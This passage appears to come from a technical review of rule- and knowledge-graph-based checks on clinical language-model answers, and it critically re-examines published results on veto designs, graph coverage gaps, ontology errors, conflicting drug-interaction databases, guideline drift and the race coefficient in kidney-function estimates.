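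*MedVA* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of retries to three. Its system chooses which parts of the body to show in a three-dimensional scan. Choices that fail a comparison with medical ontologies go back to the language model with the reasons and sometimes with alternatives. Wrong answers can still pass despite the limit. Three retries allow four attempts, and if each wrong answer has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of four passes is 59%. The software should therefore also show the clinician the rejected answers, and send the case to a person if the ontologies contradict one answer and contain nothing about the next.

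### Whether a veto gives better results

*Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies of systems that combine a language model with rules or a graph. It groups the systems into four designs by how much control the rules have over the answer, and reports larger gains where the rules had more control.

| Design | Role of the rules or graph | Median gain |
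|---|---|---|
| Structured output | A program processes facts that the language model has extracted | 9% |
| Rule-guided generation | Rules shape the model's instructions or its permitted inputs and outputs | 16% |
| Knowledge retrieval | A program fetches facts for the model to use in its answer | 26% |
| Iterative validation | A program rejects answers that break the rules, then asks again or abstains | 40% |

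The reviewers conclude that the strongest results come from systems in which the rules can veto an answer. But the four medians come from different studies, with different tasks and standards of comparison, and only 14 of the 21 studies quantified a gain. Percentage gains also depend on the starting score. One triage system raised its F1 score from 0.27 to 0.88, which the review's table lists as a gain of 226%, while a system that starts at 0.95 can gain at most about 5%. The review's text gives the triage system's gain as 125.6%, which conflicts with the table.

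The 40% appears to come from four studies, with gains of 5%, 20%, 59% and 61%, since these match the range and median that the review reports. The median is halfway between the middle two gains, 20% and 59%, so it depends heavily on those two studies.

The 20% comes from Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Prolog-Driven Rule-Based Diagnostics with Large Language Models for Precise Clinical Decision Support*. They sorted 1,797 patients into high and low risk of obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. A language model turned the guidelines and each patient's record into rules and facts, and a program written in the logic language Prolog used them to derive the patient's risk level. This system was right for 99.49% of patients, compared with 82.58% for GPT-3.5 reasoning step by step.

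That comparison overstates the system's advantage. The researchers classified the patients themselves using 14 rules, counting anyone who met at least three as high risk. A program that applies rules of this kind to the same data should be right nearly every time, so the system's score largely measures how well the language model translated the rules and records. GPT-3.5 also did better without the step-by-step reasoning, at 85.18%, and BERT, a much smaller and older language model that the researchers trained for the task, reached 92.18%.

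The Prolog program derives the diagnosis itself, so the 20% does not measure a veto either. When the program fails to produce a valid result, the language model revises the facts and rules for another attempt. Tan and colleagues report that accuracy rose after this step from 99.38% to 99.49% with Llama 3, or about two patients, and from 98.99% to 99.55% with GPT-3.5, or about ten patients.

The revision improved Llama 3's accuracy more when some of the patients' data were hidden, raising it from 84.86% to 91.43%. In a clinic, letting the language model fill in missing data would be risky. If it supplies a plausible body weight that nobody measured, the rules will still run, and the result will look as well founded as any other.

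The 59% comes from Prenosil and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic AI for auditable cognitive information extraction from medical reports*. In their system, GPT-4 extracts facts from reports on PET/CT scans of patients with prostate cancer, and an expert system verifies them against medical rules. They compared it with GPT-4 alone on 206 reports:

| Task | GPT-4 alone | With the rules | Physicians | Relative gain over GPT-4 |
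|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a patient qualifies for a study (F1) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 59% |
| Identifying recurrent cancer (F1) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5% |
| Finding the level of PSA, a blood marker | 96.6% | 100% | 98.1% | 4% |

The rules had the same power in all three tasks, and the review used the result from the task with the largest gain. If it had used the result for recurrent cancer, the median for systems with a veto would have been 13%, below the medians for rule-guided generation and knowledge retrieval. All three tasks also involve finding or working out what a report contains, which is easier to check with rules than a forecast about a patient.

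The review adds that this system blocked "100% of de-anonymization attempts". That figure is based on two reports that Prenosil and colleagues had planted, which still contained details identifying the patient. The system caught both, but a system that catches only half of such reports would catch both one time in four.

Gorenshtein and colleagues write that all 21 studies were at high risk of bias, mainly because of weak analysis, but their own table rates 15 as low risk, including those of Tan and Prenosil. The high-risk rating is easier to defend for the sleep study because of how the researchers classified the patients. The review does show that vetoes can be slow and expensive. Systems that checked and retried took 2 to 88 seconds per query, and one group reported a hundredfold increase in cost.

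### Newer models

Most of the language models in the review are old, and versions of GPT-4 are the most common. Fan and colleagues built VerClin on GPT-5.2, and its results show that rules can help a newer model even when they can't reject its answers. A reasoner finds the guidelines that apply to a patient, language models acting as specialists screen them, and GPT-5.2 receives the accepted ones before it answers. The system doesn't check the answer afterwards or make the model try again.

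On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations, VerClin scored 50.4 out of 100. GPT-5.2 scored 45.7 when given the five most relevant guideline texts and 37.6 with no guidelines. VerClin also beat the simpler method of supplying guideline texts by 74.4 to 69.9 on a second test, and the two tied at 90.5 on a third. Fan and colleagues call these results "fitted benchmark performance" because they took the guidelines from the benchmarks' own material and corrected the system using its failures on the same benchmarks. A hospital with its own guidelines should therefore expect a smaller benefit.

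Newer models also make fewer errors for a check to correct. Patel, Contractor and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of frontier Large Language Models in sleep medicine*, tested ChatGPT-5 and Grok-4 on 79 case descriptions and 897 board-review questions, and both models achieved high accuracy without a rule engine. The cases differ from those of Tan and colleagues, so the scores aren't comparable, but GPT-3.5 is no longer a useful baseline for deciding whether to add a veto. For a hospital with a current model, the 1% column of the table may be more realistic.

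## When the graph is incomplete

In the earlier example of a model that is wrong 5% of the time, 200 of the 260 errors the check missed concerned subjects outside the graph. Gaps in the graph cluster around the patients doctors and researchers know least about. A model probably makes more mistakes about those patients too, so the gaps matter more than they would if they were spread evenly across medicine.

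### Where the gaps are

In *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) report that 92% of the 17,080 diseases in their graph have no drug listed as a treatment. The other 8%, roughly 1,400 diseases, have 9,388 treatment links in total. Often the graph lists no drug for a disease because no approved drug exists. Doctors still treat these patients, sometimes with drugs approved for another disease, but the check has no recorded treatment to compare with the model's proposal.

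A rare disease may also lack its own code in the hospital's records. Orphanet, a European reference service, lists 6,527 rare diseases. *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases* (Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues, 2026) reports exact matches for 94.8% of them in SNOMED CT, but 14.7% in ICD-11 and 6.4% in ICD-10. A hospital that uses ICD-10 will usually have to store such a disease under a broader or neighbouring code, so a rule about the exact disease never applies. The SNOMED CT figure covers only names, and a disease can have a name there even if the graph contains no facts about its treatment.

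New drugs are missing partly because a graph includes only what was in its sources when it was built. In *Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs* (2026), 1,199 of about 5,000 drug–protein links from after 2022 involved a drug or protein that had no earlier links in the graph. Merging sources can exclude more new drugs. *Unifying biomedical knowledge in a modern multimodal graph* (Vittor, Noori and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph with 21.8 million links, but drugs from one of its sources were included only if they could be matched to identifiers in two other systems, and a recent drug may not have both.

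The 17,080 diseases form about 146 million pairs, too many to list. Most pairs need no entry of their own. If a patient has arthritis and kidney failure, a fact about ibuprofen and kidney failure is enough to contradict a prescription for ibuprofen. But a graph that stores only interactions between two drugs cannot record a risk that comes from three, such as the kidney injury that an ACE inhibitor, a diuretic and ibuprofen can cause when taken together.

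The graph contains little evidence about some groups of patients, such as pregnant women and frail older people, because trials have often left them out. A plain triple also doesn't record whom the researchers studied, so a result from middle-aged adults looks as though it applies to everyone.

Bias in the literature also carries over into the graph. *Bridging data and discovery*, a survey of scientific knowledge graphs, describes how well-studied subjects collect many links while neglected ones have few. It adds that databases may lack negative results, such as trials in which a drug failed, which a check could use as evidence against a proposal.

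Tests of how well systems cope with gaps tend to ignore this pattern. *Cross-Domain Feature Expansion for Tabular Medical Data via Knowledge Graphs Injection* (2026) says gaps are likely for rare diseases and under-studied populations, but simulates them by deleting parts of the graph at random. Deleting up to half the links made almost no difference to the system, which fills in missing patient data. This is reassuring for diseases with hundreds of links, but a rare disease with only one link has none left if that link is missing.

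### How coverage limits what the check can catch

The share of a model's errors that a check catches is:

share of errors caught = coverage of the errors × sensitivity on the covered errors

Coverage of the errors can be much lower than coverage of all predictions. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, mostly about common diseases, and the check catches 75% of the errors on subjects the graph covers:

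| | Common diseases | Rare diseases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Coverage of predictions | 90% | 20% | 83% |
| Wrong predictions | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong predictions covered | 36 | 8 | 44 |
| Wrong predictions caught | 27 | 6 | 33 |
| Share of errors caught | 68% | 15% | 41% |

The check catches 41% of the errors. Even flawless rules would catch only 55%, because the other errors are on subjects the graph doesn't cover. An estimate based on the graph's coverage of all predictions (83%) and the rules' catch rate on covered errors (75%) would be too high, at 62% (0.83 × 0.75). To measure coverage of the errors, a hospital needs a sample of cases in which clinicians have already found the mistakes.

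### Scoring claims against text and a graph

In *MedRAGChecker*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) ran the same checking system on four sets of health questions, with two graphs that differed in coverage. The system checks answers that language models write after reading retrieved medical passages.

First, a small language model splits each answer into claims with a subject, a relation and an object. The relation includes any negation or doubt, as in "drug A, may cause, side effect X". The researchers inspected 50 sets of claims and found redundant splitting in 12, several facts merged into one claim in 8, and an invented claim in 3.

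Other small models then compare each claim with the passages and estimate the probability that the passages support it, contradict it or do neither. The text score is the probability of support. These models learned from GPT-4.1's labels, which are unreliable for some questions. On questions from an online health forum, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o gave the same label only 32% of the time.

The graph score depends on which graph the system uses. The first, DRKG, is designed for finding new uses for drugs. A method called TransE represents each item and relation in DRKG as a list of numbers, chosen so that for facts in the graph, the subject's list plus the relation's list is close to the object's list. If d is the distance between that sum and the object's list for a given claim, the claim's score is 1 ÷ (1 + eᵈ), which is 0.5 at a distance of 0 and 0.12 at a distance of 2. The program combines this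 score with a measure of how closely the claim's wording matches the names in the graph.

The second, BioPortal, is a collection of biomedical ontologies. A claim scores 0.9 if one item's properties list the other, 0.8 if a name-matching program connects the two across ontologies, and 0.2 to 0.7 if they share ancestors in a hierarchy. If more than one of these applies, the claim gets the highest score.

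Finally, the system combines the text and graph scores. With the recommended weights, the formula is

logit(combined) = 0.7 × logit(text) + 0.3 × logit(graph)

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). For a text score of 0.93 and a graph score of 0.05, this gives 0.7 × 2.59 − 0.3 × 2.94 = 0.93, which converts back to a combined score of 0.72. The recommended threshold for support is 0.5, so the claim still passes. If the program can't link a claim to the graph, the claim keeps its text score.

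### Whether coverage explains the difference

Without a graph, the system labelled 29.2% of claims as contradicted. This rose to 34.2% with DRKG, which covered 62.7% of claims, and fell to 25.2% with BioPortal, which covered 94.2%. Ji and colleagues attribute the rise to false contradictions on claims DRKG didn't cover.

A lower rate isn't necessarily better. The answers contain the same number of false claims whichever graph the system uses, so a lower rate could mean that the system wrongly flags fewer true claims or that it misses more false ones.

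The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the method, because a claim that the program can't link to DRKG keeps its text score. An earlier version of the paper gives the same figures for each model and describes them as covering only claims linked to DRKG. The explanation could still hold for claims whose two items are both in DRKG but not connected to each other, if TransE scores those claims low. But nobody has shown that there were enough such claims to cause the rise.

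The two coverage figures may not measure the same thing either. The appendix reports DRKG's coverage of single items and, as a stricter measure, of pairs. For the three models kept in the paper's main comparison, the pair figures average exactly 62.7%, while the single-item figures average 86.0%. The paper calls BioPortal's 94.2% "entity coverage", which suggests single items. If so, the difference in single-item coverage is about 8 percentage points, not 31.

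Both figures include claims linked to the wrong item. When people reviewed 100 claims linked to DRKG, the subject was linked correctly in 78% and the object in 76%. At those rates, at most 48% of all claims were correctly linked to DRKG (0.627 × 0.76).

The results for individual models are the best evidence against the coverage explanation:

| Model that wrote the answers | DRKG coverage of pairs | Contradicted, no graph | Contradicted, with DRKG |
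|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 56% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Meditron3-8B | 57% | 14.6% | 27.3% |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 75% | 24.3% | 25.7% |
| PMC-LLaMA-13B | 39% | 57.3% | 73.4% |

DRKG covered almost the same share of claims for the first two models, but the rate halved for one and nearly doubled for the other.

The headline figures of 29.2% and 34.2% are averages over all four models, although the paper says it excluded PMC-LLaMA, whose answers were very poor. Without that model, the rate is 19.9% with no graph, 21.1% with DRKG and 20.4% with BioPortal. Switching from DRKG to BioPortal, which has higher coverage, therefore lowered the rate by only 0.7 points. The rate fell to 15.0% when the researchers added a gate that limits when the graph can affect the score.

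Any remaining difference could come from the scoring. The TransE part of the DRKG score can't exceed 0.5 unless the researchers rescale it, so it tends to lower support, while a direct match in BioPortal scores 0.9 and raises it. The graphs also differ in content, and much of BioPortal's coverage may be weak evidence, since two items can share an ancestor without either affecting the other. A fairer test would delete parts of one graph, starting with the rare diseases, and score the remaining claims the same way each time.

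### The gate

With the recommended settings, the gate lets the graph change the result only when the graph score is below 0.3 and the text score is above 0.7. Otherwise the claim keeps its text score. The gate is meant to stop weak matches in the graph from changing the scores of claims largely unrelated to it.

| Text score | Graph score | Combined without the gate | Result with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
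| 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the passages give only modest support and the graph score is very low. The claim passes only because of the gate. The gate therefore discards the graph's evidence in some cases where the text alone is least reliable.

Even when the graph score passes the gate, it rarely changes the verdict. With a text score of 0.93, the graph score must be below 0.0024 to bring the combined score under 0.5. The paper's example is the claim that doctors recommend aspirin for fever in children with viral infections. Giving them aspirin is dangerous because it can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver. The paper combines a text score of 0.93 with a graph score of −0.70 to get 0.20, but the formula can't use a negative score. Getting 0.20 would require a graph score of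 about 0.00002.

Something other than the published formula must have contributed to the fall to 15.0%. The gate can only lower a claim's support, so it can't turn a contradicted claim into a supported one. But the paper reports fewer contradicted claims and more supported ones with the gate than without a graph. A hospital that built the gate from the formula therefore shouldn't expect the same improvement.

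### What people thought of the changes

Two annotators judged 86 claims for which adding DRKG had changed the system's decision, to see whether the graph's changes were right. The combined version agreed with them on 69.8% of the claims and the text-only version on 63.4%, a difference of five or six claims. These percentages add up to 133%, so both versions must have agreed with the annotators on at least a third of the claims. The two versions gave the same label to those claims, perhaps because only the score had crossed the threshold.

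The annotators also had to judge each claim from the retrieved passages alone, without using medical knowledge. If the graph correctly contradicted a claim on grounds that were not in the passages, the study could not count the contradiction as correct.

A separate breakdown by type of claim is more useful for deciding where to use a graph:

| Type of claim | Changed decisions | Effect of the graph |
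|---|---|---|
| Drug and side effect | 47 | Corrected 72% |
| Drug and disease it treats | 63 | Corrected 68% |
| Gene and disease | 31 | Corrected 51% |
| Lifestyle and general guidelines | 58 | Made 23% worse |

These 199 decisions can't all come from the study of 86 claims, so it is unclear who judged them. The pattern is still plausible because DRKG was designed around drugs. For genes, a changed decision was about as likely to be wrong as right.

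### Making the gaps visible

The simplest remedy is to have a separate verdict for predictions that the graph neither supports nor contradicts. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, point out that a system that treats missing evidence as contradiction will report too many contradictions. In their test set, 406 of 1,752 health claims (23%) had evidence that neither supported nor contradicted them.

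Leaving unmatched claims out of the results can mislead readers about how much of an answer was checked. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes FAITH, a system that checks answers against the UMLS. If FAITH can't match the items in a claim, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and excludes it from the answer's average score. An answer with ten claims, of which only two match and look sound, can therefore score as well as one with ten sound claims. Displaying "2 of 10 claims checked" would prevent that misunderstanding. However, at DRKG's reported coverage, more than a third of claims would carry a "not checked" label. This would clutter the screen, and clinicians may learn to ignore the label as they ignore drug alerts.

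A hospital can also limit the check to subjects on which the graph has proved reliable. Based on the percentages in the table, leaving out gene claims would lose about 16 corrections and avoid up to 15 mistakes. That seems worthwhile if each change takes a clinician's time, but it reduces coverage further. The hospital would also first need to measure the graph's reliability on each type of claim.

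Publishing coverage separately for each disease and patient group would let a buyer see where the graph is incomplete. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports coverage for three pairs of easily confused nerve and muscle diseases. Keyword matching found 59%, 52% and 68% of the items on a clinical checklist in the graph. A closer check showed that only about 5–10% of the items were actually missing, while the other unmatched items were in the graph but worded differently. Of the missing items, 30% concerned treatment details such as doses, which often appear in the full text of articles but not in the abstracts the researchers used to build the graph.

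An automatic coverage figure can therefore be far too low, and correcting it takes expert time. Separate figures for patient groups would be even harder to produce, because someone would first have to record which groups each fact applies to. A small group may also have too few test cases for a precise figure.

### Filling gaps with predicted links

Developers can try to fill gaps by training a program, such as TransE, to predict missing links. If a drug acts on a protein and the protein plays a part in a disease, the program may predict that the drug treats the disease. MedRAGChecker relies on such predictions, since its DRKG score measures how plausible a link looks and not only whether the graph contains it.

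Programs that predict missing links tend to do best on items that already have many links, where predictions are needed least. Cattaneo, Bonner and colleagues (2025), in *The role of graph topology*, note that these programs often favour such items, which may have many links because they are biologically important or only because researchers have studied them more. *The probability of edge existence due to node degree* uses the number of links alone as a baseline that a prediction method should beat. For a rare disease, a program that has mostly learned which items have many links will suggest familiar drugs whether or not they suit the disease.

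Huang and colleagues designed TxGNN for diseases without treatments. The program finds diseases with similar genes and other links, then uses the graph's information about their drugs. On a conventional test, where the held-out diseases still had some known drugs, it scored 0.913 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.873 for the best older method. This test is easy because a program given a link between an antidepressant and depression can predict that the drug also treats obsessive-compulsive disorder. When the researchers removed every known drug for the test diseases, the older methods did much worse and TxGNN's lead grew to 19%.

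A model may be unable to make any prediction about a drug outside the graph. *MolBioKG* (2026) points out that a leading program for finding new uses for drugs can't score a drug that isn't in its fixed list. The test in *Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs* doesn't measure this problem, because its designers moved the 1,199 links with new drugs or proteins into the training data.

Written descriptions can help when links are scarce. *BioBLP*, which uses descriptions of diseases, did better than a standard method at predicting diseases with up to about 20 links. Developers can also extract missing facts from articles. *ChronoMedKG* (2026) did this to add the usual age of onset for 6,250 diseases that had none in any curated source. In a sample of 100, a panel of three language models rated the quoted text as supporting the stated age in 87.9% of the cases they could judge. This did not test whether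 the age was right.

Searching the literature during the check can be unreliable. When Deka and Singh gave retrieved PubMed abstracts to programs that classify health claims, the programs' average F1 score fell from 0.55 to 0.39. With the correct evidence, it rose to 0.69. The retrieved abstracts were often on the right subject but didn't settle the claim.

A literature search alone also can't vet predicted links. Vittor and colleagues had an AI agent look for published evidence on links sampled from their graph. It found support for 70.0% of them, and for 16.6% of links the researchers had made up. Suppose one predicted link in ten is true, and the agent finds support for 70% of the true ones and 16.6% of the false ones. It would then accept 70 true links and 149 false ones out of 1,000 predictions, so about two in three accepted links would be false.

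If developers add predicted links to the graph without marking them, "contradicted" may mean only that two programs' predictions conflict, rather than that the model conflicts with a recorded medical fact. "Supported" may mean that both programs learned the same mistake from the same literature. Each predicted link therefore needs a label and a lower status than a recorded fact. It can prompt a pharmacist or curator to look for evidence, but it shouldn't block a treatment or count as support for one until someone finds that evidence.

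## When the graph is wrong or out of date

A false fact in the graph can make the check give a wrong verdict, whereas a missing fact usually means it gives none. SNOMED CT once classified septic shock as a soft-tissue infection, an error that Mortensen, Minty and colleagues discovered and reported in *Using the wisdom of the crowds to find critical errors* (2014). Septic shock is a life-threatening collapse of the circulation that can follow an infection anywhere in the body. Suppose a hospital's graph contains this false link and two rules about soft-tissue infections: cefalexin tablets are suitable, and meropenem, a powerful intravenous antibiotic kept in reserve, is not.

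A wrong or out-of-date graph can make the check contradict a reasonable proposal, such as meropenem for a patient with septic shock, which may delay treatment. It can also make the check support a dangerous proposal, such as cefalexin tablets for the same patient. The reasoning is correct in both cases, because both results follow from the graph.

Wrongful support is probably harder to notice than a wrongful warning. A doctor who gets an odd warning has a reason to look at the rule behind it, but few people question a result that matches their own view. Support can also lead a doctor to dismiss a justified doubt about the tablets, because the outputs of two programs now favour them.

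### False links in SNOMED CT

Mortensen and colleagues had experts and paid online workers review 200 of SNOMED CT's "is a kind of" links. The online workers found 39 critical errors that nobody had reported before. That is almost one in five of the links reviewed, but the rate can't be applied to the whole vocabulary. The experts agreed with one another only moderately (0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so an error rate depends partly on who judges the links.

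Random samples give a better idea of how common errors are. In *Outlier concepts auditing methodology for a large family of biomedical ontologies*, an expert reviewed 100 randomly chosen concepts from the part of SNOMED CT that describes specimens and found errors in 14. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. *Taxonomy-Based Approaches to Quality Assurance of Ontologies* reviews earlier audits that found errors in about 7–11% of specimen concepts and 9–15% of procedure concepts. Many of these errors may be missing details, so the share of concepts that could cause a false verdict is probably lower.

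False links seem to be much rarer than missing ones. *An Automated Approach for Identifying Erroneous IS-A Relations in SNOMED CT*, by Hu, Shi and colleagues, describes a program that finds some of them by looking for links that run in opposite directions. For example, SNOMED CT listed reconstruction of the jaw as a kind of osteoplasty (surgical repair of bone), but osteoplasty of the facial bones as a kind of reconstruction. The program flags the links that run in the less common direction. If the two directions are equally common, as here, it passes the links to an expert without a suggestion.

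A physician confirmed that 41 of the 52 flagged links were false, as were 26 of the 48 from ties. These 67 errors came from about 3.7 million pairs of linked concepts, but the program can find only errors that show up in the concepts' names. It would probably have missed the one about septic shock.

One confirmed error in SNOMED CT classified metabolic encephalopathy as a kind of toxic metabolic encephalopathy. Both are disorders of brain function, but the metabolic form can result from liver failure or low sodium without any poison. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of the error in the records of about seven million US patients. A search for the toxic form returned 192,904 patients, up to 124,848 of whom were included only because of the false link. The true number may be lower because that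 figure also counts patients who have a separate, correct entry for the toxic form. If doctors followed a rule to look for a poison in every patient the search returned, they would also look for one in the patients included by mistake.

Corrections can be slow. Hao and colleagues found 48 of the 67 false links still in place in the September 2023 edition, 18 months after the edition that Hu and colleagues audited.

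SNOMED CT gives reasons for withdrawing concepts, but not for withdrawing the links between them. Lee, Minshall and Lau (2026), in *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*, count the concepts withdrawn by December 2025, including 38,888 duplicates, 32,800 ambiguous concepts, 9,041 outdated ones and 2,545 with technical errors. When a link is withdrawn, a hospital that compares two editions can see that it has gone, but not whether the editors thought it was false or were only rearranging the hierarchy. The hospital therefore can't easily tell which past verdicts to review.

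### Loops in the UMLS

Merging vocabularies can create errors that none of the original vocabularies contained. Bodenreider's *Circular Hierarchical Relationships in the UMLS* gives an example from the 2001 edition of the UMLS. One vocabulary lists "fever of unknown origin" as a kind of fever. Another lists "fever, unspecified" as a kind of fever of unknown origin. Both are reasonable ways to organise a list, but the UMLS treats "fever" and "fever, unspecified" as the same concept, so fever becomes both broader and narrower than fever of unknown origin.

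If a reasoner reads these links as "is a kind of", everything in the loop becomes equivalent. The reasoner then concludes that every patient with a fever has a fever of unknown origin, including a patient whose fever is from confirmed influenza. If the graph has a rule that recommends a search for hidden infections and cancers in patients with fever of unknown origin, the check will support that search for the patient with influenza.

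Bodenreider found about 1,800 loops between two concepts and 120 longer ones in the UMLS, which then had some 800,000 concepts. Another 13,000 concepts were linked to themselves, which is logically harmless since everything is a kind of itself. The UMLS is now more than four times as large, so these counts may no longer apply. Bodenreider also found that only about a quarter of the hierarchical links were labelled with the type of relation. Some links meant "part of", and a reasoner that treats those as "is a kind of" would infer, for example, that a finger is a kind of hand.

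A consistency test doesn't detect loops, because they consist only of positive facts. A program can find them by following the links upwards from each concept, but deciding which link to remove is harder. One step of Bodenreider's repair can delete both links between two concepts if each concept has another parent, which risks losing a correct link. *Auditing hierarchical cycles to locate other inconsistencies in the UMLS* describes a later method meant to find and delete only the wrong links.

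### Facts extracted from papers

Graphs built from the text of papers can have far higher error rates. In *A crowdsourcing workflow for extracting chemical-induced disease relations from free text*, a program marked the chemicals and diseases in abstracts, and online workers decided which chemicals caused which diseases. The workers reported 1,211 causal links, of which 635 (52%) were not in the expert reference set. Leaving out cases where the program had marked the terms wrongly reduced that share to 43%. Some of the remaining mismatches were due to errors in the reference set. Current language models may do better, but a builder should measure the error rate before using the extracted facts in a check.

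Extracted negative facts need particular care because they allow the check to contradict a prediction. *A hybrid approach toward biomedical relation extraction training corpora* describes a collection of sentences about genes and physical traits that a program had labelled. In one part of the collection, the program had labelled 3,823 relations as false. Online workers who reviewed that part judged only 283 relations false and excluded 1,071 others, so they must have relabelled at least 2,469 (65%) of the program's "false" relations as true. If a builder had stored the original labels as negative facts, a check would have contradicted many correct predictions.

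Yang, Xu and colleagues demonstrated in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* that fabricated papers can also corrupt graphs built automatically from the literature.

### Drug databases that disagree

Even databases that experts maintain for prescribers differ widely. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) compared the *British National Formulary*, the French medicines agency's *Thesaurus* and Micromedex, a commercial American database. Together the three listed 121,351 interacting drug pairs, 78% of which appeared in only one of them.

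The databases differ partly because they cover different drugs. But even among drugs that all three covered, 56% of the pairs were in only one database and 16% were in all three. Severity ratings also differed. Of the 6,970 pairs that all three listed, 82% were in the database's most serious categories in Micromedex, 52% in the *Thesaurus* and 43% in the *Formulary*. Kontsioti and colleagues suggest that commercial databases may list too many pairs because their owners fear being sued for leaving one out.

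Smaller comparisons also show that drug-interaction databases disagree. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, three databases rated 61%, 16% and 22% of the same 107 interactions as major. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* reports that only 19% of 1,684 interactions were in all three databases it compared.

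High agreement between drug-interaction databases can be misleading, because most pairs of drugs don't interact. According to *Categorical Analysis of Database Consistency in Reporting Drug–Drug Interactions for Cardiovascular Diseases*, Drugs.com and WebMD gave the same answer for 77% of 19,652 pairs, but for most of the pairs they agreed on, neither site listed an interaction. Among the roughly 5,900 pairs that at least one site listed, the two gave the same severity for only 24%.

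A hospital that uses several databases must decide how many of them have to list a pair before the check issues a warning. The figures from Kontsioti and colleagues show how much depends on that decision:

| Databases that must list the pair | Pairs that trigger a warning | Share of all listed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 121,351 | 100% |
| At least two | 26,643 | 22% |
| All three | 6,970 | 6% |

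Alerting doctors whenever any one of the three databases flags an interaction would add to the many alerts they already override, but waiting for all three to agree would miss some serious interactions. Micromedex, for example, didn't list the interaction between the antifungal drug voriconazole and tadalafil, although voriconazole raises the amount of tadalafil in the body. A reasonable compromise is to interrupt the doctor when at least two databases rate an interaction as serious, and to make the rest available to a pharmacist.

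### Guidelines that disagree

Clinical guidelines conflict too. Since 2017, American cardiology guidelines have defined high blood pressure as 130/80 or above, while European guidelines use 140/90. A patient at 135/85 therefore has high blood pressure under the American definition but not the European one. If a builder puts both definitions in one graph under the same name, the graph becomes contradictory as soon as it includes such a patient.

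This conflict disappears if the graph has two concepts, "high blood pressure, American definition" and "high blood pressure, European definition". The check can then report that the patient meets only the American definition. Two guidelines that recommend different treatments for the same patient are harder to reconcile, because the doctor can follow only one. The hospital can choose a guideline in advance, usually the national one, and apply only its rules. It could also prefer the newer guideline or the one with stronger evidence, but a program can't do that reliably unless someone has recorded each rule's date and grade of evidence.

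When two guidelines conflict and neither is clearly better, the software should show both recommendations with their sources and not block either. A program that picks one without showing the other would present a disputed view as established medicine. The disagreement is also useful to a doctor, who may know that one panel was writing for older patients.

### How quickly guidance changes

A rule that was correct when written can be wrong a few years later. Shekelle and colleagues (2001) examined 17 guidelines from a US government agency and found that seven needed a major update and six a minor one. They estimated that one in ten such guidelines was out of date after 3.6 years and half were after 5.8 years.

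Single recommendations last longer than whole guidelines. Neuman and colleagues (2014) followed 619 of the strongest recommendations in American heart guidelines into the next edition. The panels kept 80%, weakened or reversed 9%, and dropped 11%. A check that still used the old edition would therefore apply the 9% that the panels had since weakened or reversed. The panels kept recommendations based on several randomised trials more often than those based on opinion, which is another reason to store the grade of evidence.

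Sometimes new evidence shows that an established practice never worked. Prasad and colleagues (2013) reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) found the practice no better than the alternative, or worse, and 138 (38%) confirmed it. The practices that failed were in normal use until the results appeared. Researchers are more likely to test practices they doubt, so the 40% figure doesn't apply to medicine as a whole.

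After a promising trial in 2001, many hospitals used insulin to keep intensive-care patients' blood glucose between about 80 and 110 mg/dL. In 2009 a much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, found that 27.5% of patients under this tight control died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% of those with a looser target. A check based on the earlier advice would have contradicted a model that proposed leaving a patient at 150 mg/dL, even though that proposal was safer.

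Drug databases also change. In 2019 the French *Thesaurus* gave its mildest rating to the combination of the antidepressant paroxetine and the painkiller tramadol. Paroxetine makes tramadol less effective and raises the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. Kontsioti and colleagues report that the 2020 edition changed the rating to "not recommended". A hospital still using the 2019 file would have kept showing a mild notice or none.

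### The race coefficient in kidney-function estimates

The kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product, from the blood, so doctors use its concentration to estimate how well they are filtering. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a lower number means worse function. A standard equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, it was:

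eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

The researchers included the coefficient because, in their data, Black participants had better measured kidney function on average than other participants with the same creatinine level. But an average difference between groups may not hold for an individual, and the equation estimated every Black patient's kidney function to be 15.9% higher than that of an otherwise identical patient who was not Black.

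This mattered most near the cut-offs for treatment. In the United States, adults who are not on dialysis can start accumulating time on the kidney transplant waiting list once their eGFR is 20 or lower. For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 mg/dL, the equation without the coefficient gives 141 × 0.187 × 0.680 = 17.9, so he qualifies. If he is Black, the coefficient raises the result to 17.9 × 1.159 = 20.8, and he can't start accumulating time until his kidney function gets worse.

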